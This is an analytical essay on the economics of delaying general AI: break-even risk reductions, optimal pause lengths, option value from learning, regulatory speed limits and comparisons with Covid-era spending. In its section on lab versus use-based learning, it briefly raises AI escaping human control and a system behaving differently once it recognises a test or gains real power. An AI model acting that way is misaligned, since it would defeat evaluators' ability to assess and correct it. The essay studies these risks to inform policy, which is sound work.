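A ten-year delay can be better than deploying general AI now and still be several years too long. Suppose safety work removes one percentage point of risk in the first year and nothing after that. In the lasting-gap case from the basic calculation, a ten-year delay breaks even if it cuts risk by 0.49 points, so this delay would be better than deploying now. But a one-year delay would remove the same risk and would need a cut of only 0.05 points to break even. The other nine years would not reduce the risk any further.

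It is therefore better to decide one year at a time. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more percentage points than are needed to make up for the harm of the delay. The yearly reduction usually shrinks, because researchers solve the easier problems first and because less risk remains to remove. The delay should end when the next year's reduction would no longer outweigh the harm of waiting.

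Suppose the risk starts at 3 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, the second by 0.27, and so on. The table assumes that the delay loses half of a 0.5-point increase in growth and that output catches up afterwards.

| What the delay gives up | Cost of the first year (points) | Best length | Risk at the end |
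|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.0007 | 22 years | 0.3% |
| Output, and the chance to prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 | 12 years | 0.8% |
| Output, and the chance to prevent all deaths | 0.7 | No delay | 3% |

Each further year without danger from AI is also worth something, which would add a year or two to the first two answers.

This rule can stop a delay too early if progress comes in bursts. A method for testing AI systems might take three years to build and lower the risk only in the third. The first two years would look worthless if each year were judged separately, so anyone who expects such a breakthrough should compare whole delays of different lengths.

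### When only humanity's survival counts

Bostrom cites a simple version of this reasoning that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder assumes the only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and eventually has safe superintelligence. Each year of waiting carries a small chance, λ, that something other than AI destroys humanity first, but it also raises the chance that the AI will be safe. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as the chance of safe AI grows by a proportion greater than λ each year.

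If the risk P from AI falls at a steady proportional rate *r*, waiting should stop when

P = λ / (λ + r).

If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent and AI risk falls by a tenth each year, the reasoning supports waiting until the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. That takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20 percent.

Binder also points out that a selfish actor would stop delaying sooner. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would deploy once the risk of an AI catastrophe fell to about 9 percent. Publishing a safety technique that cut this risk from 15 percent to 5 percent could therefore make the world less safe, because it could persuade that government to deploy when humanity would do better to wait.

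### When individual deaths count

Bostrom replaces the danger to humanity with the danger that each living person faces from disease, ageing and accidents. (The paper draws no sharp line between general AI and superintelligence.) The first model compares deploying now with never deploying. The average person alive today can expect to live another 40 years. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Deploying raises life expectancy if

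(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

As with Jones's risk cutoff, that limit doesn't settle how long to wait. Bostrom's timing model adds safety progress. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before general AI and m₁ the rate after a safe deployment, so that m₁ is 1/1,400. Waiting one more year then has three effects, each measured as a share of a 1,400-year life:

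1. A fraction m₀ of people die during the year. Each of them loses a 1 − P chance of the long life, so the cost is m₀(1 − P).
2. The survivors live an ordinary year first and still have the same life expectancy after deployment. That extra year is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, or m₁.
3. Safety work lowers P, which raises everyone's chance of surviving deployment by the same amount.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile while

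yearly fall in risk > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

Differentiating the paper's full formula for life expectancy gives the same condition. Bostrom sets m₀ to 1/40, to match the 40 years of remaining life. At a 20 percent risk, the required fall in risk is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007 = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points a year.

### The death rate that decides the answer

An annual death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right life expectancy but the wrong timing of deaths. It implies about 205 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. Real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply near its end, and 1 in 40 is roughly the rate for Americans in their early seventies.

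The condition compares deploying now with deploying a year from now, so it needs the share of people who will die in that year. With the actual world rate of about 0.73 percent, the required fall at a 20 percent risk is only 0.5 points a year. (This is close to the yearly exchange rate that comes from comparing deaths with extinction.)

Such a change can lengthen the wait from months to more than a decade. The next table assumes a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year.

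| Yearly loss from waiting | Rate | Risk at which waiting stops | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes, as in Binder's model | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Deaths at the actual world rate | 0.73% | 5.9% | 12 years |
| Deaths at 1 in 40 | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |

The middle answer is slightly too long because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If their death rate reached 0.9 percent, the delay would be about nine and a half years.

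The right death rate to use also differs from person to person. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, someone with a 0.25 percent chance of dying this year should accept a delay that cuts the risk by 0.13 percentage points, while someone with a 10 percent chance should demand a cut of almost 8. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want general AI sooner than the young and healthy. So should people whose lives are now miserable, because they have less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

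Bostrom argues that old age seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might relieve. He is answering the possible objection that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life and loses little by dying. The paper also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

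Good narrow AI reduces the harm of waiting by lowering m₀. If it halved the world death rate, the yearly cut in catastrophe risk needed to justify waiting would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points when the risk is 20 percent. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine without general AI will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to deploy general AI, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

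### How the best delay varies with safety progress

The table shows the waits in Bostrom's model and, in brackets, the waits recalculated at the actual death rate. The left column shows the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes.

| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (none) | None (27 years) |
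| 10% | None (none) | 8 months (12 years) | 9.4 years (20 years) |
| 50% | 7 months (2.4 years) | 2.6 years (4.4 years) | 3.9 years (5.7 years) |
| 90% | 8 months (1.2 years) | 1.3 years (1.8 years) | 1.7 years (2.2 years) |

The longest waits occur when progress in reducing the risk is fairly slow, because waiting achieves too little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon finished if it is very fast. The death rate also matters much less when progress is fast. The waits can be even longer when the starting risk is very high. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the paper's table gives 14.3 years, but a reader in Bostrom's comment section reran the model and found the correct figure is 31.4.

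The best wait also depends on how people value future years. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years, and the risk is still almost 18 percent when it ends.

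Discounting lowers the required yearly fall in risk by the discount rate times the risk, which is 0.6 points in this example. That is more than the 0.5 points required at the actual death rate, so waiting another year would be worthwhile even if the risk stayed the same. A shorter expected life after AI has a similar effect. If it were 140 years instead of 1,400, the extra ordinary year would be worth ten times as large a share of it, and at the actual death rate a 20 percent risk would again justify waiting without any safety progress. Bostrom's case for hurrying therefore depends on an extremely long life after AI as well as a high death rate before it.

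### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built general AI but before they deploy it widely. Before the system exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with safety work. The easy discoveries would soon run out, so he assumes fast progress at first and much slower progress later.

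In one scenario, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year after that. The comparison below applies the yearly rule to this scenario, starting from a 20 percent risk.

| Period | Risk at the start | Fall in risk (points a year) | Required fall, death rate 1 in 40 | Required fall, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
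| First 3.6 months | 20% | 24 | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| Next 12 months | 13.9% | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.56 |
| After that | 10.5% | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.58 |

The reasoning supports a pause of 1.3 years at both death rates, as does the paper's fuller model. The death rate hardly matters because the abrupt slowdown in progress determines the length of the pause. At the actual death rate, though, slightly faster progress in the final stage would justify a longer pause.

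The same reasoning can favour building general AI sooner and then pausing before deployment, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, general AI would normally arrive in five years, and safety work before then removes only 5 percent of the risk a year. With a 20 percent starting risk, the best plan is to build the system at once, study it for 1.3 years and deploy it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

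The plan requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading company is the least likely to do harm, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up, but leads are currently only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it could also push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another one when it would help more. These risks are a reason to prepare for a late pause, but they don't show that an early one would fail.

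### Objections to Bostrom's answer

Most critics object that the model counts only people who already exist. In the comments on Bostrom's post, Oliver Habryka pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of life-years leaves out.

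Bostrom replied that in the paper he was exploring one moral view that may deserve some weight, not claiming that it is correct. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist centuries from now. He also said that people who care about their children would want a longer wait, but people who care about their ageing parents would want a shorter one. His point about families is fair for relatives alive today but doesn't cover anyone born later.

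Giving future generations even a little weight changes the timing a lot. The reader who found the table error also asked how long the wait would be if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008 and, by Bostrom's formula, the risk at deployment fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent. Waits a decade apart can therefore be almost equally good for people now alive, so we can have little confidence in the exact optimum.

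The same reader criticized the 97 percent result by pointing to a footnote that allows the risk to mean the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the first model also implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrific, but a 97 percent chance that everyone dies seems even worse to anyone who cares about the future, because in the first case the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

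Bostrom answered that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. It leaves out how benefits are shared, and deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. The objection shows that average life expectancy is a poor basis for such a large gamble, but it is weaker against the rule for waiting one more year, where both sides of the comparison can be small.

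In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom argues that most people would probably reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom therefore wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Haggstrom also worries that policymakers will take the results literally, including the cases where immediate deployment is best even at a 95 percent risk. Those cases assume that safety work achieves nothing, and they disappear when the future is discounted by 3 percent a year and life after AI is no better than before.

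Bostrom writes that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. When Kulveit made a similar point about choice, the reply was that an analysis of risky surgery can inform a patient who still makes the final decision. This analogy is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle who should decide for everyone else.

### What six months would gain or lose

Houlden's extension of Jones's first model counts income instead of deaths. In this version, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction while it runs. A six-month pause lowers that yearly chance to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, but the economy grows at only 2 percent a year during the pause.

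The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case, but in most cases it lowers that value, by up to around 0.4 percent. It helps only if γ is low, so that extra wealth stays valuable, and if either the pause removes a tenth of the yearly danger or the planner discounts the future very little. A low γ favours the pause because a planner with a low γ runs AI for much longer, and a lower yearly risk is worth more over decades than over a few years, even though a low γ also makes the wealth lost to delay more valuable.

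Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if each year of waiting cuts the yearly danger by 10 percent. The published answers include pauses of 5 and 13 years, which would reduce the danger from 1 percent a year to 0.6 and 0.27 percent. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had stopped at the best answer near its starting point and missed better ones further away. New code found more cases where some pause was best. The post still shows the original table, so the pause lengths of zero in it are not evidence that pausing is pointless.

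### Risk limits when nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise limits on both danger and delay. In the model, a laboratory that would finish development in 18 months at full speed divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. The main scenario allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late and caps the three leading companies' combined risk at about 5 percent a month.

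Whether both promises are possible depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's monthly hazard would be 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times.
2. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power on safety. The work therefore takes at least 17 months.
3. Full-speed development plus the permitted delay gives the laboratory 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

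One workable plan puts all computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. The laboratory's computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, it gives the results mentioned earlier, an 8 percent risk instead of 75 percent and a 13 percent loss of services over five years. Customers also receive no services for the first 30 months. If safety research is fully as productive as assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety work also leaves an 8 percent risk but loses only 4.1 percent of the services.

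Gan disagrees with Bostrom about when to pause, mainly because existing AI can still be dangerous while researchers study it. Another month of pause reduces the total risk only if the new knowledge lowers later risk by more than the existing model adds during that month. In the main scenario, pausing at the start is best, and after about 16 of the 18 months, a pause with safety research at its usual level does more harm than good. A later start can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and older knowledge becomes less useful. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, a year's pause works best starting in the ninth month, but it lowers the risk only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

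### What Gan's trade is worth

Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately. The conversion between them below is not Gan's, and it values an average remaining life at 180 years of consumption.

Suppose AI services over the five years were worth as much to people as everything they consume today, which is a very high estimate. Losing 13 percent of five years' services would cost 0.65 years of consumption, or about $36,000 per person. Dividing 0.65 by 180 gives a break-even of 0.36 percentage points. If the services were worth a tenth as much, the break-even would be 0.04 points.

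The plan lowers the chance of catastrophe by 67 percentage points. If this is halved, as with other estimates of takeover, an average person's risk of death falls by about 33 points, roughly 90 times the higher break-even. The ratio is this large mainly because the scenario starts from a 75 percent risk.

If the same plan removed the same share of a 3 percent risk, the risk would fall by 2.8 points, to about 0.2 percent. That reduction is still about eight times the higher break-even. It would also justify a year's delay for someone who expects general AI to end all deaths, an expectation that raises the break-even by about 0.7 points. A starting risk of 0.4 percent would fall by 0.38 points, which is barely enough to offset the higher estimate for lost services and not enough to offset missed cures as well.

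These inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the project's guess that strict safety rules would lower the risk to about 40 percent, and assumes that those rules are equivalent to a year's pause. On that basis, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that slowed development by limiting the computing power for AI research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

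### Estimates of how fast risk falls

In these models, how long a delay is worthwhile depends as much on the speed of safety progress as on anything else, and the published figures for that speed are all guesses or assumptions.

| Source | Assumption | Share of danger removed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, before the system exists | 5 or 10% a year | 5 or 10% |
| Binder, example | 10% a year | 10% |
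| Greenblatt | A well-timed five-year pause halves the risk | 13% |
| Houlden | Six months removes 5 or 10% | 10 or 19% |
| Gan, ordinary safety research | 8.3% a month | 64% |
| Bostrom, first months with the system | 70% a year | 70%, if it lasted |

The high figures apply when very capable AI already exists and can help with the research, while most of the low ones apply to an earlier period or to a long pause. This supports Bostrom's view that timing matters, but it could just mean that people who expect AI to speed up every kind of research expect it to speed up safety research too.

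These figures can be used to judge the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, about 13 years from now. Suppose superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, but deploying it now carries the 37 percent risk of death derived earlier from the project's example. At the actual world death rate, delaying would be better than deploying now if it brought the risk below about 32 percent, before counting lost income. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk would be about 9 percent by 2040. The final year of delay would still lower the risk by about one point, more than the 0.6 points needed to justify that year.

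With a 3 percent starting risk and the same medical benefits, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. But if superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths and output caught up afterwards, the example at the start of this section supports a delay of 12 years, almost to 2040. The proposal therefore makes sense both for people who think the danger is high and for people who think it is modest but expect few cures.

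## When waiting shows how large the danger is

The calculations so far treat the risk from general AI as known, but published estimates run from below 1 percent to above 30 percent. People might learn during a delay which estimates are closer to the truth. If they could cancel deployment when they learned that the risk was high, the delay could be worthwhile even if it made general AI no safer.

### A risk of either 1 or 20 percent

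Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent, and ten years of research would reveal which. The other inputs come from Jones's second model, with γ at 2, growth of 10 percent with general AI and 2 percent without it, and no health gains. As before, the risk cutoff is 4.9 percent today and 4.0 percent in ten years. Values are in years of today's consumption per person.

| Choice | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% | Average |
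|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 338.3 | 273.3 | 305.8 |
| Never deploy | 325.0 | 325.0 | 325.0 |
| Wait ten years, then deploy regardless | 333.4 | 280.0 | 306.7 |
| Wait ten years, then deploy only if the risk is 1% | 333.4 | 325.0 | 329.2 |

Without the research, society can only go by the average risk of 10.5 percent. That is well above the cutoff, so the best choice is never to deploy, which is worth 325 years of consumption. With the research, society can deploy AI only in the safe case, which raises the value to 329.2 years. The difference of 4.2 years, or about $230,000 per person, is the value of keeping the option open. According to *Metis AI* (2026), Arrow and Fisher described this "quasi-option value" in 1974, in work on irreversible environmental decisions.

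Learning how large the risk is also reduces how much a delay must lower it. Without that learning, safety work would have to cut the average risk by 6.5 percentage points, from 10.5 to 4.0 percent, before waiting and then deploying beat a permanent ban. If the research reveals the risk, waiting beats the ban even if the risk doesn't fall.

The same thing happens when the 20 percent case is less likely. If its chance is only one in ten, the average risk is 2.9 percent and deploying now beats a ban. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 1.3 percentage points to match deploying now if nobody learned anything in that time, but it would need no cut if people learned how large the risk was. With that knowledge, no cut is needed as long as the 20 percent case has at least a 9 percent chance.

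Information has value only if it could change the decision. If general AI halved mortality, the cutoff would be about 28 percent in ten years. A planner would then deploy in both cases, so learning which was true would have no value. The same is true with logarithmic utility.

The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the test is and how soon it gives a result. Suppose a test always passes a safe system but misses a dangerous one a fifth of the time. After a pass, the average risk is still 4.2 percent, just above the cutoff, so the planner would still refuse to deploy and the test would be useless. If it missed a dangerous system only a tenth of the time, it would be worth 1.9 years of consumption, less than half the value of a perfect test. A perfect test that took one year instead of ten would be worth 6.3 years of consumption.

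### Adopting gradually when harm is irreversible

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study learning in an economy where each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, in which case a disaster occurs at a random date. Some of the sectors using it then cannot switch back, and they suffer damage proportional to how productive the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, and they learn at the same speed however many sectors have switched.

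A sector should switch when

this year's gain in output > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if that happens.

The left side grows as the new technology's advantage increases, and the chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one. Sectors should therefore switch slowly at first and then faster, starting with the least harmful and ending with the riskiest.

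Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to 8 percent after 20 years without one and to 3 percent after 40. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year. The table applies their switching rule to the two growth rates they consider for the new technology.

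| Growth with the new technology | First sector switches | Last sector switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | After 18 years | After 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | After 9 years | After 59 years |

Faster growth brings the first switch forward but delays the last by 16 years, because irreversible damage grows along with the technology. At the example's 4 percent discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows forever has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent and $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short wait gives up a smaller share of it. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, because the technology would then eventually be worth using even after a disaster.

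Jones's cutoffs move in the opposite direction, with faster growth justifying more risk. The two results are compatible because Jones compares having AI with never having it, while Acemoglu and Lensman compare having it now with having it later. In Jones's comparison, faster growth means that refusing AI gives up more.

Acemoglu and Lensman's dates are a poor guide to how long to delay general AI. The disasters they consider, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, reduce output but leave people alive. Their model also requires the discount rate to be higher than the growth rate, so it can't handle 10 percent growth at a 4 percent discount rate, and the $500 figure is so large partly because the 3.8 percent growth rate is so close to the 4 percent discount rate. Their finding on the order of adoption is more useful. They show that keeping a new technology out of the most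 dangerous sectors for a time can be better than letting firms choose, because firms ignore part of the harm. The same logic applies to delaying general AI while narrow tools stay in use.

### When only use reveals the harm

A year without visible harm is weak evidence of safety if hardly anyone used the technology. The economist Joshua Gans models this point over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). (He is not Li Gan, the economist who wrote about risk limits.) Using AI brings a benefit *b*, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so it rises from zero with no use to 100% with full use.

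If people can stop using AI once they discover harm, they should adopt it fully as long as the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight on the second period. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.) For example, let the benefit be 1, the damage 5 and the weight 0.9. Without learning, AI is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. With learning, the limit rises to 32 percent, because a bad first period costs less than missing out on a technology that may be safe.

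If people can't stop, a partial start is often best. In the same example, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 15 percent would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but should start with 73 percent of the economy. A planner who puts it at 22 percent would refuse AI if there were nothing to learn, but should try it in 44 percent of the economy to find out more.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", where evidence arrives without anyone using AI, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption compared with no learning.

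| | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower if AI looked worthwhile, faster if it did not |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if AI looked worthwhile, otherwise no change |

We learn little from a delay when harm depends on how millions of people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives as examples misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them.

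This argument is much weaker for extinction. Gans's planner discovers the harm in the first period and acts on it in the second, but after an extinction there is nobody left to act. Learning through use could help only if smaller, survivable failures came first. Gans mostly considers ordinary harms from current AI and associates catastrophe with general AI, so the paper is a better argument against delaying today's tools than against delaying general AI.

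### A speed limit for either kind of learning

A regulator may not know whether learning comes from scaling a technology up or from waiting. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm learns in both ways. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the firm decides in each period how far to scale it up but can't scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to gamble than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

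At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows. It sets that level as a cap, which moves as evidence arrives, and lets the firm choose anything below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have within the model.

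The proof relies on the firm's appetite for risk. If even this firm stops short of the cap, it must have seen something bad enough that society would want it to stop too. Letting the firm act on its private knowledge therefore leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had made every decision, and equally well off if the firm knows nothing extra.

A regulator might also be tempted to abandon its policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among policies with this guarantee, only the moving cap would never give the regulator a reason to replace it, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they allowed learning only through use and derived a fixed tax with a hard quota on experiments.

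The theorem doesn't determine how high to set the cap, which still depends on the chance that the technology is bad and on how much is at stake. These are also the inputs to the break-even calculation. In the example of a 1 or 20 percent risk, the cap would be zero until the research was finished, then either rise to full deployment or stay at zero. A speed limit can therefore be a complete halt or a cap so high that it never affects anyone.

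### Which kind of learning applies to general AI

Whether AI would escape human control depends partly on the system itself, and researchers can study its faults without releasing it. They can also look for the same faults in narrower AI. Gans accepts that lab results carry over when the process under study stays the same in real use, as with medicines and building materials. It is unclear whether they carry over for a system that might behave differently once it has real power or recognises a test.

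Many tests may also be necessary. Bostrom's timing results mostly treat the risk as known, but he also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass four out of five such tests on average. If the risk is initially thought equally likely to be 1 or 20 percent, the system would have to pass eight tests in a row to bring the average risk below the 4.0 percent cutoff.

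Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That is a fair judgement of those systems, but their record is much weaker evidence about general AI. If the danger begins only when AI can overpower people, we should expect no significant harm before then, whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. The same problem affects Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the absence of bad news is a good sign.

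Developers could check how much their contained tests reveal by recording, before each release, which failures the tests predict and how often those failures would occur. If the predictions matched what happened after release, waiting and testing would be a reliable way to learn about the danger. If serious failures kept appearing that no test had predicted, people would be learning things from use that they could not learn in the laboratory. In that case, they could stop in time only if the failures started small and grew with use.

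Expert forecasts give little sign that either kind of learning has settled how large the danger is. In 2026, after years of heavy AI use and testing, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Their figure was only slightly below the one specialists gave in 2022, though the panels and questions differ.

Some learning doesn't require a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers shifting computing power from customers to safety research, which doesn't slow development. In the 18-month scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. A delay should get credit only for benefits beyond these. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed plan before knowing how well safety research works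 loses little, unless that research also makes AI more capable. Learning how productive safety research is may therefore be worth much less than learning how dangerous AI is.

### Delays that nobody can extend

If developers will deploy general AI after ten years regardless of what research finds, the research has no option value. In the example, that delay is worth 306.7 years of consumption, which is 0.9 years more than deploying now. The whole gain comes from postponing the danger. The same delay would be worth 22.5 years more if deployment could be cancelled. If a government could stop deployment only half the time in the dangerous case, half of those 22.5 years would be lost.

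*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, notes that waiting is a real option only if whoever waits has a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision left to make. A country acting alone may have that right only briefly. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If research to measure the danger took three years, it would come too late to affect the decision. An enforceable agreement with the rival would make the same research valuable, even if it did nothing else to reduce the risk.

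A government must also be able to end the delay. If a temporary halt became permanent whatever the evidence, society would lose the benefits in the safe case, and the halt would be worth 325, the same as a ban. A law with a fixed end date would allow deployment even if the tests went badly. Requiring a regulator to renew or lift the delay according to test criteria agreed in advance would avoid both problems, as long as the regulator had the power to act on the results.

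## What other fields have paid to avoid catastrophe

At $10 million a life, cutting an average person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000. That price is based mostly on small everyday risks, such as those of dangerous jobs. Governments and households have made large sacrifices to avoid disasters, and some of those sacrifices also imply a price per percentage point of risk.

### Covid-19

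Jones estimates that during the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. With output of $85,000 per person, the loss was $3,400 each, or about $11,000 per percentage point of mortality risk, which is a ninth of the calculated price.

But the price depends on how many deaths the precautions prevented, and the 0.3 percent counts deaths that happened despite them. About 1.3 million Americans died, or 0.39 percent of the population. An early study from Imperial College London projected that 0.81 percent would die if nobody took precautions. On that forecast, the response cut the risk by 0.42 percentage points, at $8,000 per point. Hall and colleagues also use a lower forecast of 0.44 percent, which reduces the cut to 0.05 points and raises the price to about $65,000 per point.

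Covid victims also lost fewer years of life than the average person would lose in an extinction, about 14.5 instead of 40. Adjusting for this raises the two prices to roughly $22,000 and $180,000. The calculated $100,000 lies between them, so the pandemic is a weak test of that figure.

In principle, people should have been willing to pay much more than they did. Hall and colleagues' lower estimate, 28 percent of a year's consumption, is about $4.1 trillion, nearly five times the lost output. (Jones's 2025 paper gives the figure as 28 percent of GDP, which is a larger sum.) But the $4.1 trillion is what Americans would pay to prevent every death, and the precautions didn't prevent every death, so the gap doesn't prove that Americans undervalued their lives.

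Such estimates depend heavily on who dies. With the higher death rate, people would give up 41 percent of a year's consumption to prevent all the deaths and 23 percent to prevent only those of people under 65, although the median victim was about 75. Hall and colleagues value all the deaths at $6.1 trillion. The economist Luigi Zingales reached $65 trillion by assuming 7.2 million deaths instead of 2.7 million, and 50 years of life lost per victim.

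During the COVID-19 pandemic, places that lost more output did not reliably save more lives. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020), in *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19*, sorted countries, cities and US states by deaths and lost GDP, and found examples of every combination. Germany, Japan and South Korea had few deaths and small losses, while New York City and Lombardy had many deaths and large losses. California had few deaths but a large loss, and Sweden had many deaths but a small loss. Luck and policy each explain some of this. A badly designed delay to AI could likewise lose output without making anyone safer.

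The pandemic was also easier to respond to than the danger from general AI. Deaths rose within weeks, and many people stayed at home before anyone ordered them to. To delay general AI, governments would have to act before it had killed anyone. Jones adds that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount to spend.

### Spending money instead of time

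Jones uses the pandemic to introduce a different question, which is how much to spend on making AI safer if development goes ahead. The answer is a share of GDP, *s*, given by

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With values Jones considers cautious, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

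In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. The baseline risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table gives some of Jones's results.

| Case | Best spending (share of GDP each year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
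| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including starting risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When starting risks went up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

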